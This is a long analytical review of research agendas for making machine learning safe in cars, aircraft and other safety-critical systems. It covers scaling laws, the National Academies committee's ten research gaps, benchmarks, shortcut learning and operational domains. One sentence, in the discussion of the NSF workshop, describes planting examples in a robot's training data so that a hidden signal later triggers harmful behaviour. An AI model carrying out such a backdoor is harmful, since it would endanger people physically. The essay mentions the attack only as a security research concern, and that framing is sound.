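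Waymo's researchers have published better evidence about scale itself. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 models to predict how cars, cyclists and pedestrians would move, using 447,000 hours of human driving. As they increased the computing power used in training, the error followed this curve:

L(C) = a × C^b + L∞

C is the computing power, L is the error (the training loss), and a and b are constants fitted to the results. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as C grows. L∞ is the part of the error that more computing power does not reduce.

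The researchers also let the models drive in simulation. They counted a run as a failure if the car crashed or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. Larger training budgets led to fewer failures, which supports the claim that scale improves driving as well as prediction.

The rate of improvement is the problem. Suppose, hypothetically, that ten times more computing power halves the number of failures. Going from one failure in a thousand to one in a billion means cutting failures by a factor of a million, or halving them about 20 times. That would take about 10²⁰ times as much computing power, even if the failure rate had no lower limit. The calculation is not a reliable forecast, because a better training method can reduce failures at any given amount of computing power, but the improvement would then come from the method as well as the scale.

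The floor may not be permanent either. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that much of it comes from their limited data, overlapping training examples and simplified descriptions of each scene. Some of it may still reflect real uncertainty, since no model can reliably predict whether a pedestrian will change her mind.

Other studies disagree about how long adding data keeps helping. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) found that more data steadily brought planned paths closer to human ones, but driving in simulation did not keep improving in the same way. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), models that imitated human drivers levelled off after about 20,000 scenes. Baniodeh and colleagues used almost 60 million half-minute segments, so the plateau at 20,000 probably reflects those models and their training method more than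 a general limit.

Rare events are the hardest test for scale. The 447,000 hours of driving covered 5.6 million miles, much of it driving straight ahead. An event that happens once in ten million miles would probably not appear in that data. In 200 million miles it would appear about 20 times, so a company with a large fleet would have some examples to learn from, but there will always be rarer events. Developers can collect difficult scenes deliberately, but *nuReasoning* (2026) finds that the training labels for end-to-end models still mostly describe paths and objects, which limits what the models can learn about reasoning through ambiguous situations.

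Scale will probably keep improving learned components, and broad knowledge may help them handle some events absent from driving records. But neither the measured improvements nor the makers' own designs give reason to think that scale alone will achieve the failure rates safety engineers ask for.

### Breadth and the operational domain

Broad training data can also make a safety case harder to write. The National Academies committee points out that researchers usually define the conditions a model can handle only implicitly, through the data they used to train or test it. A foundation model's data cover so much that those conditions become harder to describe. A developer who trained a detector only on dry daytime roads in Phoenix can at least say which conditions the data leave out, whereas one with data from 70 countries may not know whether they include enough examples of level crossings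 in fog.

Machine-learning researchers can reply that a company doesn't have to use a model everywhere it might work. It could train on data from 70 countries and then allow the car to operate only in central London, below 50 km/h and with no snow on the road. The operational domain would be as clear as a narrow model's, and the car might cope better with surprises within that domain. The two design philosophies are therefore more compatible than they first appear.

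But the company would still need evidence from central London that the car is safe there, even if it had succeeded in other cities. It would also have to repeat much of the work of showing safety for each new city, which reduces the savings that made a single general model attractive.

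## The committee's position and its ten research gaps

The National Academies committee keeps the safety engineers' standard of tolerable risk but shares the machine-learning researchers' view that nobody can write down everything a machine has to recognise. It holds that learned components "will never be perfect", so engineers have to design the rest of the system around those components' mistakes.

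If a car's camera software misses a pedestrian, its radar may still detect the person. The software can also help by reporting how uncertain its output is. In one National Academies example, a vehicle can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, so it slows down as it approaches and gets a better view.

Aircraft designers have long worked this way. But the committee doesn't hold to this position entirely, because it also finds that developers must redesign learned components to keep a verified level of accuracy throughout their operational domain. If developers could do that, engineers would have much less need to plan for mistakes. The two aims are compatible, since better components rely less on safeguards, but they require different research and compete for the same funding.

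### The five findings

In plain words, the committee's five summary findings are these.

1. The two fields must reconcile their different methods, standards and cultures.
2. Machine learning now equals or beats people at many tasks. In physical systems it makes new applications possible, but it also brings risks such as misclassified objects and malicious attacks.
3. Today's learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, because their statistical methods discount rare events and can't guarantee steady performance in all conditions. Developers must redesign them to close this gap.
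4. Putting these components safely into machines takes a new engineering discipline. Machine-learning researchers have to think about whole systems, and safety engineers have to accept what is distinctive about machine learning.
5. Guidance on governing machine learning has improved, but safety-critical systems still need new standards, regulations and tests, some of them general and some specific to one industry.

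The committee's boldest claim is that developers must verify accuracy across the whole operational domain. On a city street, that domain includes objects nobody has thought of, and the committee doesn't explain how to verify accuracy on those.

### Four qualities of a safer component

The committee wants researchers to improve four qualities in learned components. One is uncertainty quantification, the ability to estimate how likely the component is to be wrong about a particular input. Engineers should be able to count on high accuracy when the estimate is low, and the system should take precautions when it is high.

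Traceability lets engineers find the cause of an error. If a car's detector mistook a crouching man for a bin, they would want to know whether the training images lacked crouching people or whether the car was driving outside its operational domain.

Competence modelling is the ability to detect inputs outside what the component has learned, such as an X-ray that shows a new disease. This differs from uncertainty about a familiar case, because a network can be very confident about an image unlike any in its training data. SafeTRANS's *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023), a German research plan, calls this overconfidence a known fault of neural networks.

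The last quality is robustness, which means staying accurate under a known range of disturbances, such as rain or a blurred lens.

These qualities can conflict. According to SafeTRANS, training a network to withstand the worst possible small change to an image typically makes it less accurate on ordinary images. SafeTRANS also found almost no work on guaranteeing all the desired properties at once, which a safety-critical system would need.

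### The ten gaps

The National Academies committee turns these wishes into ten research gaps.

| Gap | What the committee wants | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Data requirements | Tools for stating what data a component needs and for collecting them | Researchers usually start from data that somebody has already collected |
| 2. Benchmarks | Public data sets and learning tasks for safety-critical uses | Few exist, and they cover very few applications |
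| 3. Learning methods | Algorithms and theory that keep risk low as the mix of situations changes | Traditional theory assumes that the mix stays the same |
| 4. Shortcut learning | Practical ways to prevent it, or at least detect it | A component can be right for reasons that later stop holding |
| 5. Explanation | Methods that trace outputs to image features or training examples, at scale | Present methods take too much human labour |
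| 6. Representing uncertainty | One general method for complex predictions, such as the paths of all nearby road users | Each new problem seems to need its own method |
| 7. Calibration | A general way to make complex uncertainty estimates match real error rates | Researchers now improvise |
| 8. Verification | Proof methods that work on large networks, and wholly new approaches | Current tools are orders of magnitude behind the networks in use |
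| 9. Evaluation | Tests of whole systems, from development through to operation | Researchers mostly test models alone |
| 10. Metrics and guardrails | Measures and limits for specific tasks and scenarios | A general accuracy score doesn't measure safety |

The list fits the committee's position poorly. The first eight gaps mainly concern how to train, explain, calibrate or verify the machine learning component. Safeguards around that component appear only in the tenth gap, where the committee writes almost entirely about metrics. Yet in the webinar that Frueh covered, Pappas called guardrails "the most immediate challenge that we face".

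Most of the ten gaps concern the machine learning component, so an agency that split its money evenly among them would spend most of it there. The report's structure partly explains this emphasis, since the committee covers the engineering process in one chapter and research on machine learning in the next. Better components also help the safeguards, because a car can't slow down for an uncertain detection unless the detector reports its uncertainty.

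None of the ten gaps is devoted to competence modelling, although the committee counts it among the four qualities and says that any system in an open world will encounter new things. The committee raises the subject in an unnumbered list of questions at the end of the chapter, such as how to estimate how many kinds of object are missing from the training data.

### A benchmark that measures risk

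The proposal for benchmarks gives the best idea of what the new discipline might look like. The committee wants each data set to divide a task into scenarios and to put a number on the harm that could follow in each. Developers would then have to keep risk below a limit for a whole range of possible mixes of scenarios. In symbols, for every mix in the range:

Σ pₛ × eₛ × hₛ ≤ tolerable risk

Here pₛ is the share of encounters that belong to scenario s, eₛ is how often the component fails in that scenario, and hₛ is the harm when it does.

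Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 100,000 by day and one in 1,000 at night, and that a miss at night does twice as much harm. If 5 per cent of encounters happen at night in summer, the risk is 0.95 × 0.00001 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.001 × 2, or about 0.00011. If 30 per cent happen at night in winter, the risk rises to about 0.00061, more than five times as high for the same detector. A developer who tested only on the summer mix could miss the problem, but this benchmark would require the detector to pass on both the summer and winter mixes.

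The method takes severity and frequency from safety engineering, and the search for a detector that meets the limit from machine learning. But someone has to put a number on each harm and decide which mixes to include, and the method still leaves out any scenario that nobody listed. The committee also warns that a single model built to suit every mix may be so cautious that it performs poorly. It suggests combining several models or switching between them as conditions change.

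### Testing a detector and testing a car

Engineers can test reliability, robustness and resilience both on the model alone (learner-centred evaluation) and on the whole system (application-centred evaluation). The tests for a braking car might look like this.

| Quality | The detector alone | The whole car |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability, in expected conditions | Find pedestrians in new photographs that resemble the training images | Stop for a moving dummy on a dry track in daylight |
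| Robustness, in slightly different conditions | Find them in light fog | Stop in time although fog shortens the camera's range |
| Resilience, when the unexpected happens | Flag an object unlike any in the training data | Pull over safely after the camera fails at speed |

A better score for the detector doesn't always mean a safer car. If a more accurate network takes 0.3 seconds longer to process an image, a car at 50 km/h travels another 4 metres before it starts to brake. A detector that finds more pedestrians may also raise more false alarms and cause needless braking.

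The National Academies committee slightly overstates the case when it calls application-centred evaluation of learned systems "largely a green field". Its own chapter on society and regulation describes a United Nations regulation that requires automatic lane-keeping systems to pass a standard set of driving scenarios before approval. In the same chapter, the committee identifies the harder problem that no test track can cover enough variations of weather, light and traffic. It therefore wants to supplement the tracks with detailed simulations, and to use track tests to check that the simulations are accurate.

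Testing a model on its own is part of development, but the committee found little research, and few standards or established practices, for evaluating learned systems during integration or in operation. Engineers keep changing the training data, parameters and configuration after release, and small changes can have very large effects, so they would have to repeat the tests throughout a system's life.

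The committee cites HELM as an early example of measuring more than accuracy. This 2022 benchmark scores language models on seven properties, including calibration, robustness and speed. The committee thought language models weren't ready for safety-critical use, but NVIDIA has since tested one in a car on the road, which makes such measurements more urgent.

### Embodied AI and graduate training

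The National Academies committee's most ambitious idea is its call for a bold national effort on "embodied AI", meaning AI that exchanges energy and information with its physical surroundings. The effort would bring together researchers in AI, computer vision and safety-critical systems. The committee thinks embodied AI has generally lagged behind work on language, information retrieval and games. The call appears in the opening chapter but not in the findings or the list of gaps.

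The committee's model is the cyber-physical systems initiative of about 2000. A presidential advisory committee and a federal programme that coordinates computing research urged the government to support work on joining computers to machinery. The National Science Foundation (NSF) and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later ran programmes with the agencies responsible for transport, agriculture, health and standards.

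That is a good precedent for a government creating a new field at the boundary between disciplines. The committee says the programmes had "a profound impact" but gives no figures to support this. It also doesn't propose a lead agency or a budget for the new effort. A public programme would now have less control over the direction of research than it might have had in 2000, because companies build many of the leading models with their own money.

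The committee's plans for education are more concrete. It wants graduate courses that combine machine learning with system safety, security and human–machine cooperation, and meetings that bring machine-learning researchers together with specialists from particular industries. It also wants training for regulators, who need to understand the technology they regulate. According to Frueh, committee member Jonathan How added that companies could train the engineers they already employ. This may be the easiest part of the agenda to carry out, since universities can start courses before the research gaps are closed.

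### What other agendas include

SafeTRANS, a German research cluster for transport safety, submitted its plan to the country's research ministry in December 2021 and published a slightly modified version two years later. Werner Damm, who sat on the National Academies committee until July 2024, moderated the work. Researchers drew up 47 challenges in eight groups, and representatives of Bosch, SAP, Siemens, Trumpf, Volkswagen and ZF contributed their companies' priorities.

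Much of the SafeTRANS plan overlaps with the American list, but it covers in much more depth how people and machines work together, which the committee largely left to other studies. One challenge is how a car can judge whether a driver who has been allowed to stop watching the road is ready to take over again. Some companies thought they couldn't solve this with current techniques. Another set of challenges concerns instability. If many machines learn from each other's behaviour, each one's adjustment changes the conditions for the rest, and the whole group may start to oscillate.

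The German plan also covers legal liability and how to build safety cases. It is surprising that the committee's ten gaps leave out safety cases, since engineers building one have to combine statistical evidence about a network with proofs about conventional software. The committee asks for public benchmarks, whereas SafeTRANS intends to measure progress on applications that its industrial partners choose.

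*Science of Safe AI* (2025) came out of an NSF workshop that the computer scientist Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania. The participants, who included Pappas, began with the more basic question of what "safe" means. Their answers included keeping a machine within physical limits, withstanding attackers and behaving in ways that people can understand. A model that gives the right answer for the wrong reason is unsafe by the last standard.

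The workshop also covered chatbots, AI agents and deliberate attacks, which the committee left out or treated briefly. For example, an attacker might plant examples in a robot's training data so that a special signal later triggers harmful behavior. This is a security problem, but the harm would be physical, so the committee's boundary between safety and cybersecurity is hard to maintain. The workshop participants wrote much less than the committee about how to specify and collect training data.

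Neither document contains a budget, but Carchidi (2026) offers one in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a policy report for the New Lines Institute, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington. He cites the committee's study and proposes $200 million of federal investment in the first year, with annual increases bringing the five-year total to about $1.5 billion. He also recommends $80 million to $100 million over five years for a new NSF research institute.

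The money would go to neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic. Carchidi wants one working group to plan new ways of evaluating such systems within three to six months. A second would have a month to decide whether autonomous systems need a readiness scale like the Pentagon's, which runs from basic research through testing to use in the field. Citing the engineer Mary Cummings, he argues that generative AI largely skipped the testing stage.

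Carchidi rejects the idea of accepting errors and containing them. He argues that an unreliable component threatens the whole system, and that if engineers isolate it until its output no longer matters, they lose most of the benefit of using it. This directly challenges the committee's position, but it leaves out a middle course. If a safeguard has to take over on one journey in a thousand, the learned component still drives on the other 999. Carchidi's argument would be stronger if it concentrated on whether engineers can build a safeguard that reliably recognises that one journey.

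The National Academies committee is also more cautious about neuro-symbolic methods. It expects them to make models easier to explain, but says that they work mainly in simulation, rely on hand-tailored designs and struggle with unfamiliar tasks. None of its ten research gaps is about these methods. Both SafeTRANS and the NSF workshop list them as promising, so they probably deserve some support. Carchidi concedes that they could fail but defends the spending as a hedge, noting that neural networks also once seemed unlikely to succeed. This is a good reason to fund the research, but a weaker reason to build a $1.5 billion programme around a single approach.

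### An agenda without priorities

The National Academies committee calls its work "an initial roadmap", but it doesn't rank the ten gaps, estimate their cost, set dates or explain how to tell when a gap has been closed. A statement such as "New and improved tools are needed" could remain true for decades. The committee's statement of task barred it from making recommendations, which may have discouraged it from giving spending advice, but it could still have described what success would look like.

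In some cases the committee already had what it needed to set concrete targets. To pass its proposed benchmark, a system must keep risk below a limit for every mix of scenarios. For verification, the committee cites an annual competition that compares proof tools for neural networks, and it could have set a size of network for those tools to verify by a certain year.

Some of the gaps also have a natural order. Researchers have to choose how to represent uncertainty before they can calibrate estimates of it. New learning methods for changing scenarios will be hard to compare until someone builds the benchmarks.

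SafeTRANS did attempt a ranking. Each company scored the industrial challenges from 1 to 10, and the organisers estimated how much each research challenge would contribute to solving each industrial challenge. They also recorded which research challenges depended on others. The published example shows how difficult ranking is. For one company's goal of demonstrating system safety, 43 of the 47 research challenges received the same score of 9.40, and the other four received 4.70. These scores would be of little use to a research ministry deciding what to fund first. The method might separate the challenges better for a narrower goal, because almost everything contributes to system safety.

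### Funding and reception since publication

NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, the most relevant American funding programme, stopped taking proposals before the committee published. NSF launched it in 2023 with the Good Ventures foundation and Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the committee's study. HigherGov's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a grant listing, gives the available funding as $20 million. In the first round, 11 projects shared $10.9 million, according to the news site ExecutiveGov.

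The final deadline in NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), was January 2024, 21 months before the committee's report came out. NSF has since archived the call. Carchidi proposes a first-year budget ten times the programme's total budget.

DARPA has worked in this area for longer. The National Academies committee credits DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme with a "pivotal role" in advancing the verification of learned systems. Carchidi mentions two further DARPA projects, ASIMOV and Artificial Intelligence Quantified, as related work on judging autonomous systems, but both are for defence. No agency appears to have built a civilian programme around the ten gaps.

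The published response also seems to have been small. *National Academies Report Calls for Stronger Machine Learning Safety Standards*, Gaulin's article in the trade magazine Lab Manager, drew lessons from the study for laboratories adopting AI. Carchidi uses the study more substantially. He relies on the committee for the standard machine learning has to meet, then asks the government to fund a technique that isn't on the committee's list.

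## Whether training data can serve as a specification

Safety engineers want the function of every part of a system written down. The National Academies committee gives this up for learned components and says that a component's specification is its set of training examples, an idea that Redman and colleagues had already rejected. The first research gap the committee lists is the need for tools to work out which examples those should be.

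The committee would keep written requirements. A carmaker would still write down that the car must stop before it reaches a pedestrian, and only the detector's specification would become a collection of labelled images. The practical reason, according to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on vision-based aircraft landing, is that developers mostly turn to machine learning because they can't specify the operational domain well.

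### What examples leave out

A requirement to detect any adult within 26 metres covers every adult, whereas a million labelled photographs specify the correct answer only for those photographs. They can include only a tiny fraction of the images a car might encounter. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible black-and-white images of just 10 by 10 pixels, and a car's camera produces much larger images in colour. The committee accepts that a specification made of data will always be incomplete.

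To fill the gaps, developers rely on what the committee calls a form of smoothness. An input that lies between two training examples should get an answer that lies between their labels. For a component f that estimates a number, and a fraction λ between 0 and 1, this means roughly:

f(λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂) ≈ λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

If one training image shows a pedestrian 20 metres away and another shows her at 30 metres, the component should estimate the distance as about 25 metres for a scene halfway between them.

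"Between" is hard to define for photographs, though. If software averages the two images pixel by pixel, the result shows two faint pedestrians, not one at 25 metres. The network has to learn features that have a meaningful halfway point, such as apparent size. It can also change its answer abruptly between nearly identical images, as the classifier did when it mistook a school bus for an ostrich. Sometimes the right answer does change abruptly. When a traffic light turns from amber to red, the image barely changes, but the car has to stop.

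Smoothness does not help outside the range of the examples. For example, a network learns little about toddlers from photographs of adults between 1.5 and 1.9 metres tall.

Mistakes in training data are also harder to find than mistakes in a document, because nobody checks a million labels as closely as a reviewer can read twenty pages of requirements. If an annotator labels a crouching man as a bin, a detector that classifies him as a bin has met its specification.

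### From scenarios to data requirements

The committee's revision of the left side of the V-model starts with a scenario catalogue, which divides the operational domain into what the committee calls an exhaustive set of situations. For a car, these include turning right across a pedestrian crossing and merging onto a motorway. Each entry can specify the weather and whether parked vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists are present. The catalogue should also include deliberate attacks that the car has to withstand.

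Designers then decide which learned components the system needs. A vision system typically has at least three: one to find and recognise objects, one to detect unfamiliar inputs, and one to check that the car is still inside its operational domain.

The designers state how much training data each component needs in each scenario and what the data should contain. They usually have to collect some data first to find out how much the scenes vary, how noisy the sensors are and how often annotators make mistakes. The committee calls the ways in which scenes can differ "dimensions of variability", such as the height, width, colour and speed of other vehicles. To use invented numbers, the pedestrian detector might need 40,000 images for right turns across a crossing, at distances from 5 to 40 metres and in light from noon sun to street lamps. The images would have to include at least 2,000 people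 in wheelchairs and have no more than one wrong label per thousand.

Safety engineers could use a document that specifies the training data. An auditor can count the wheelchairs in the data set and check a sample of the labels. But the document doesn't specify the detector's behaviour, so a detector trained on a perfect data set could still miss people.

Some evidence suggests that variety in training data deserves this much attention. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025), a paper on driving models, cites a large robotics study in which performance in new settings improved steadily as researchers added more kinds of surroundings and objects. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* cites work by Zheng and colleagues, who found that adding rare driving scenarios helped more than adding scenarios at random.

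Designers lack good tools for finding the dimensions of variation that matter. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a data set varies most, but those directions may describe overall brightness and contrast rather than whether someone uses a wheelchair. Under gap 1, the National Academies committee wants tools that describe variation at every level, from raw signals to meaning, and combine that description with engineers' analysis of the operational domain. It also suggests using simulators and generative models to produce examples that are hard to collect.

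### Accuracy targets and an independent team

Designers also set an accuracy target for each scenario, with stricter targets where mistakes do more harm. Suppose the tolerable risk is 10⁻⁵ per encounter, and a miss at night does twice as much harm as a miss by day. If the limit has to hold for any mix of day and night driving, including a journey entirely in the dark, the miss rate multiplied by the harm cannot exceed 10⁻⁵ in either scenario. The detector may then miss one pedestrian in 100,000 by day, but only one in 200,000 at night.

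Ordinary training gives little weight to rare night images. To correct for this, developers can collect more of these images and multiply the penalty for each mistake by the harm it could do, a technique called cost-sensitive learning. Researchers could compare such methods on the benchmarks the committee wants under gap 2. Those benchmarks would cover ordinary classifiers as well as components that detect unfamiliar inputs, control machines or model human users.

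A target also depends on the rest of the design, since a carmaker can pay for more data or pay to handle more errors elsewhere. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows how to derive one from a conventional safety assessment. Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, considers a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. The assessment allows it to miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The camera software has time to examine 12 images and confirms a sign if it finds one in at least 6 of them. If it misses each image with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of missing the sign is:

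P(missed sign) = Σₖ₌₇¹² C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ

Here C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. With p = 0.1, the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is below the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴, so a detector that fails on one image in ten would be good enough. Pai also calculates that about 26,400 independent samples would make it 99.9 per cent certain that the measured error rate was within 0.012 of the true one.

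This is a good reply to engineers who think that nobody can write a testable requirement for a learned component. The target is easy to meet partly because the pilot is still the main safeguard and a missed warning counts as a minor failure. It also depends heavily on misses being independent from one image to the next. Suppose one sign in a hundred is so faded that the detector misses it in all 12 images. The detector could still miss fewer than one image in ten on average, but the system would miss at least one sign in a hundred, which is 50 times the limit. A scenario catalogue would solve this by giving faded signs their own target, but only if someone thought to include them.

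To catch such omissions, the committee's process ends with a separate verification team writing its own data requirements and collecting its own data. The committee also suggests having several teams write requirements independently and treating close agreement among them as a sign that the requirements are valid. Teams with similar training and experience can overlook the same thing, however, which weakens agreement as evidence. Disagreement may be more useful, because the other teams can check any item that appears on only one team's list.

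### How much data a target needs

A learning curve plots a component's error against the amount of training data. The committee wants designers to measure the beginning of the curve, extend it, and read off how much data they need for their target. The simplest formula is:

e(n) = a × n⁻ᵇ

Here n is the number of examples, e is the error rate, and a and b are constants fitted to the measurements. With an illustrative exponent of b = 0.35, cutting the error rate to a tenth takes 10^(1/0.35), or about 720, times as much data. A detector with a 5 per cent error rate after 100,000 examples would therefore need about 72 million examples to reach 0.5 per cent.

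Reaching an error rate of 10⁻⁹ requires reducing the error by a factor of 50 million, which takes about 10²⁷ examples. A billion cars each taking ten pictures a second would need about three billion years to collect that many, and people would also have to label the pictures.

The exponent of 0.35 is realistic. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) measured an exponent of 0.309 for ImageNet image classifiers when only the first guess counted, and 0.488 when any of the top five guesses could be right. These exponents give very different forecasts from the same starting point.

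| Exponent | Source | Examples for 0.5 per cent | Examples for 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.309 | ImageNet, first guess | 172 million | about 10³⁰ |
| 0.35 | Illustrative | 72 million | about 10²⁷ |
| 0.488 | ImageNet, best five guesses | 11 million | about 6 × 10²⁰ |

Both ImageNet exponents come from the same kind of network and the same images, so the scoring method alone changes the first forecast by a factor of 15. None of the three makes an error rate of 10⁻⁹ remotely possible. But Pai's example shows that the error rate for a single image seldom needs to be that low.

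Short forecasts can work well. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) predicted the error on ImageNet to within about 5 per cent from smaller models trained on an eighth of the data. But reducing a model's error rate from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent requires 720 times as much data.

For driving, estimates of how much training data a model needs have been too low even when they extrapolated only fourfold. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained NVIDIA driving models on up to 8,192 hours of data and measured how far their predicted position was from the real one after three seconds. Using results from up to 2,048 hours, they estimated that the model would need 4,793 hours to reach an error that actually took 8,192. For turns, the estimate was 2,789 hours, about a third of the data needed.

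The overall error in their curves also has a floor, at about 54 per cent of the error after 16 hours of data, so by this fit no amount of extra data would halve the 16-hour error. A 5 per cent improvement on the 8,192-hour result would take about 273,000 more hours. The floor depends partly on the network, because a larger one matched that result with only about 3,000 hours. But when the researchers let their models steer in a simulator, the distance between failures stopped improving after 256 hours of training data, at about one kilometre. A designer who relied on prediction error alone would have kept adding data after it had stopped improving the driving in that simulator.

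These results support the committee's idea of treating each scenario separately. Almost 92 per cent of the data showed cars keeping to their lane. When Naumann and colleagues added two side cameras, the overall error barely changed, but the error on turns and lane changes fell by 4 to 5 per cent. Baniodeh and colleagues found a similar difference in Waymo's data, where predictions improved faster for the company's own car than for other vehicles.

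More data can make a component worse. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) examined learning curves for 24 standard methods on 265 data sets and found that about 14 per cent departed significantly from the usual shape. Some got worse as the data grew, and others improved suddenly after a long flat stretch. The share was 28 per cent for simple neural networks. The study used tabular data rather than images, and much smaller training sets than a carmaker would have, so the percentages may not apply to a carmaker's systems. But a designer who extrapolates a curve from a pilot study assumes it has the usual shape.

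### Shortcuts

A component can meet its accuracy target for the wrong reason. In the National Academies committee's example, a system for telling bears from dogs used snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear.

Suppose 95 per cent of the bear photographs show snow and 95 per cent of the dog photographs don't. A network that classifies the photographs only by whether they show snow is right 95 per cent of the time. Its accuracy is the same on test photographs from the same source, so the usual test doesn't reveal the problem. The network then labels a bear in a summer forest as a dog. Likewise, a pedestrian detector that had learned to rely on the stripes of a crossing would miss people who cross elsewhere.

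Shortcut learning is a serious objection to using data as a specification, because the examples fit the intended rule and the shortcut equally well. For example, the rules "bears have this shape" and "bears stand on snow" agree on almost every photograph, so one can't tell from the data which rule the engineer meant.

Engineers can look for shortcuts with mutation tests, in which they change something that shouldn't affect the answer. For example, they can cut a bear out of a snowy picture, paste it onto grass and run the network again. If the answer changes from "bear" to "dog", the network was probably using the background. They can also add altered pictures like this to the training data, so that snow no longer predicts the answer. Both methods require someone to suspect the background first, and a badly pasted bear may confuse the network for reasons unrelated to the snow.

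Explanation methods can suggest what might be wrong with a model. Some highlight the parts of an image that contributed most to the output, so an engineer might see the snow highlighted rather than the bear. Attribution methods look for the training examples that most influenced a decision. If the model classifies a bear on grass as a dog and the most influential examples are all dogs on lawns, the engineer knows which photographs to add. The National Academies committee compares both kinds of method to a programmer's debugger, and under gap 5 it calls for versions that need less human labour.

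Besides the problem of scale, these methods may identify the wrong cause of an output, and the committee's discussion of them gives no figures for how often they find the real one. An engineer might be reassured when a method highlights the bear in a photograph, even if the network was responding to the edge between fur and snow. The written explanations from NVIDIA's driving model also didn't always match its actions before further training. Researchers could measure reliability by planting a shortcut, such as a small blue mark on every bear photograph, and counting how often an explanation points to it. Until an explanation method has passed tests like this, mutation tests are probably better evidence, because they show directly what happens when the background changes.

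The committee's larger aim under gap 4 is to guarantee that everything a component learns has a causal basis. Causal learning methods look for relationships that still hold when someone changes one factor and leaves the rest alone. They often need data from controlled interventions, such as photographs of the same bear on snow and on grass. Some interventions are too dangerous to carry out, such as sending children into the road in fog to test a car's detector. Carmakers can simulate that scene safely, but the component may then learn features that exist only in the simulator.

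### Operational domains, written and derived

A scenario catalogue divides up an operational domain, so somebody has to define the domain first. Researchers at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, have tried to define domains both by hand and from data.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for writing a specification by hand. Developers describe how people will use the system, list everything in its surroundings that could affect it, add information from industry standards and experts, and record the result in a table. The paper includes an example table for software that helps pilots avoid mid-air collisions.

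| Condition | Included or excluded | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Included | 10,000 to 66,000 feet |
| Airspeed of the other aircraft | Included | 0 to 600 knots |
| Density of other aircraft | Included | Up to 0.06 per square nautical mile |
| Adverse weather | Excluded | Any |

A second, more detailed table covers the learned component alone. It adds how often each value should occur in the data and which sensor supplies it. Translating one table into the other can be hard, because the limits engineers set for a system don't always match limits in the data. For example, "daylight" is a clear condition for a driver, but a camera in a tunnel at noon records a dark image.

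Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, work in the other direction. Their software starts from recorded conditions that engineers accept as part of the domain. For any new condition x, it calculates a closeness αᵢ(x) between 0 and 1 to each recorded condition, then combines them:

α(x) = 1 − Π(1 − αᵢ(x))

If a condition x has a closeness of 0.6 to one recorded condition, 0.5 to another and almost zero to the rest, the total is about 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. x belongs to the domain if its total reaches a threshold. The software sets this threshold so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of valid conditions.

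The researchers tested this on collision-avoidance software whose true domain they already knew. More than 99 per cent of the conditions that the method accepted belonged to the domain. But because the recorded flights never entered large parts of the domain, the method accepted only 59 to 63 per cent of the valid conditions for the part that handles vertical manoeuvres, and 46 to 66 per cent for the horizontal part, depending on the threshold.

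The method's errors are mostly on the safe side, since it rarely accepts a condition it should reject. A simpler method, which stretches a surface around all the data, wrongly accepted 55 per cent of test points from a region the researchers had excluded. The new method accepted 4.2 per cent, and 0.55 per cent once they gave it examples of excluded conditions.

However, the data record only where aircraft have flown, not where it is safe to fly. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the domain will include an unsafe condition if it appears in the accepted records and exclude a safe one if nobody recorded it. All four also worked on the 2025 paper, which warned developers not to generate a domain from existing data alone. They present the new method as a supplement to expert judgement, which seems to be its proper use. Engineers could compare the domain generated from data with the one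 defined by experts and investigate any differences.

### Whether a catalogue can be exhaustive

Werner and colleagues consider an operational domain complete only if it includes every attribute that matters for safety. They assume that anything not listed in their tables has no effect, and developers have to check that assumption later.

A forgotten attribute is a worse problem than a large number of combinations. Ten attributes with five values each give almost ten million combinations, but engineers can group them, sample them and test the most dangerous ones. They can't do any of this for an attribute they forgot to list.

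*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) shows that designers can miss a requirement even in aviation, where engineers know the operating environment well. In its example, a take-off component has a speed limit of Mach 0.4, or 40 per cent of the speed of sound, which heavy cargo aircraft can exceed during take-off. If the designers never meant to exclude cargo aircraft, they have left out a requirement and will discover this only when the system is in operation. A missing attribute is harder to notice than a wrong limit, because every listed value can be within its range while the aircraft is in conditions that nobody considered.

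A warehouse operator who controls what enters the building can probably compile a nearly complete catalogue of scenarios. For a city street, designers can make the catalogue formally complete by adding an entry for "any other object in the road", and they can write a sensible response to it, such as slowing down and leaving plenty of room. But they can't say what data the entry needs, because once they collect pictures of an unknown object, it is no longer unknown. The committee notes the same paradox in collecting data for novelty detectors. Data can therefore specify the listed scenarios, but the catch-all entry needs the kind of written rule that safety engineers wanted.

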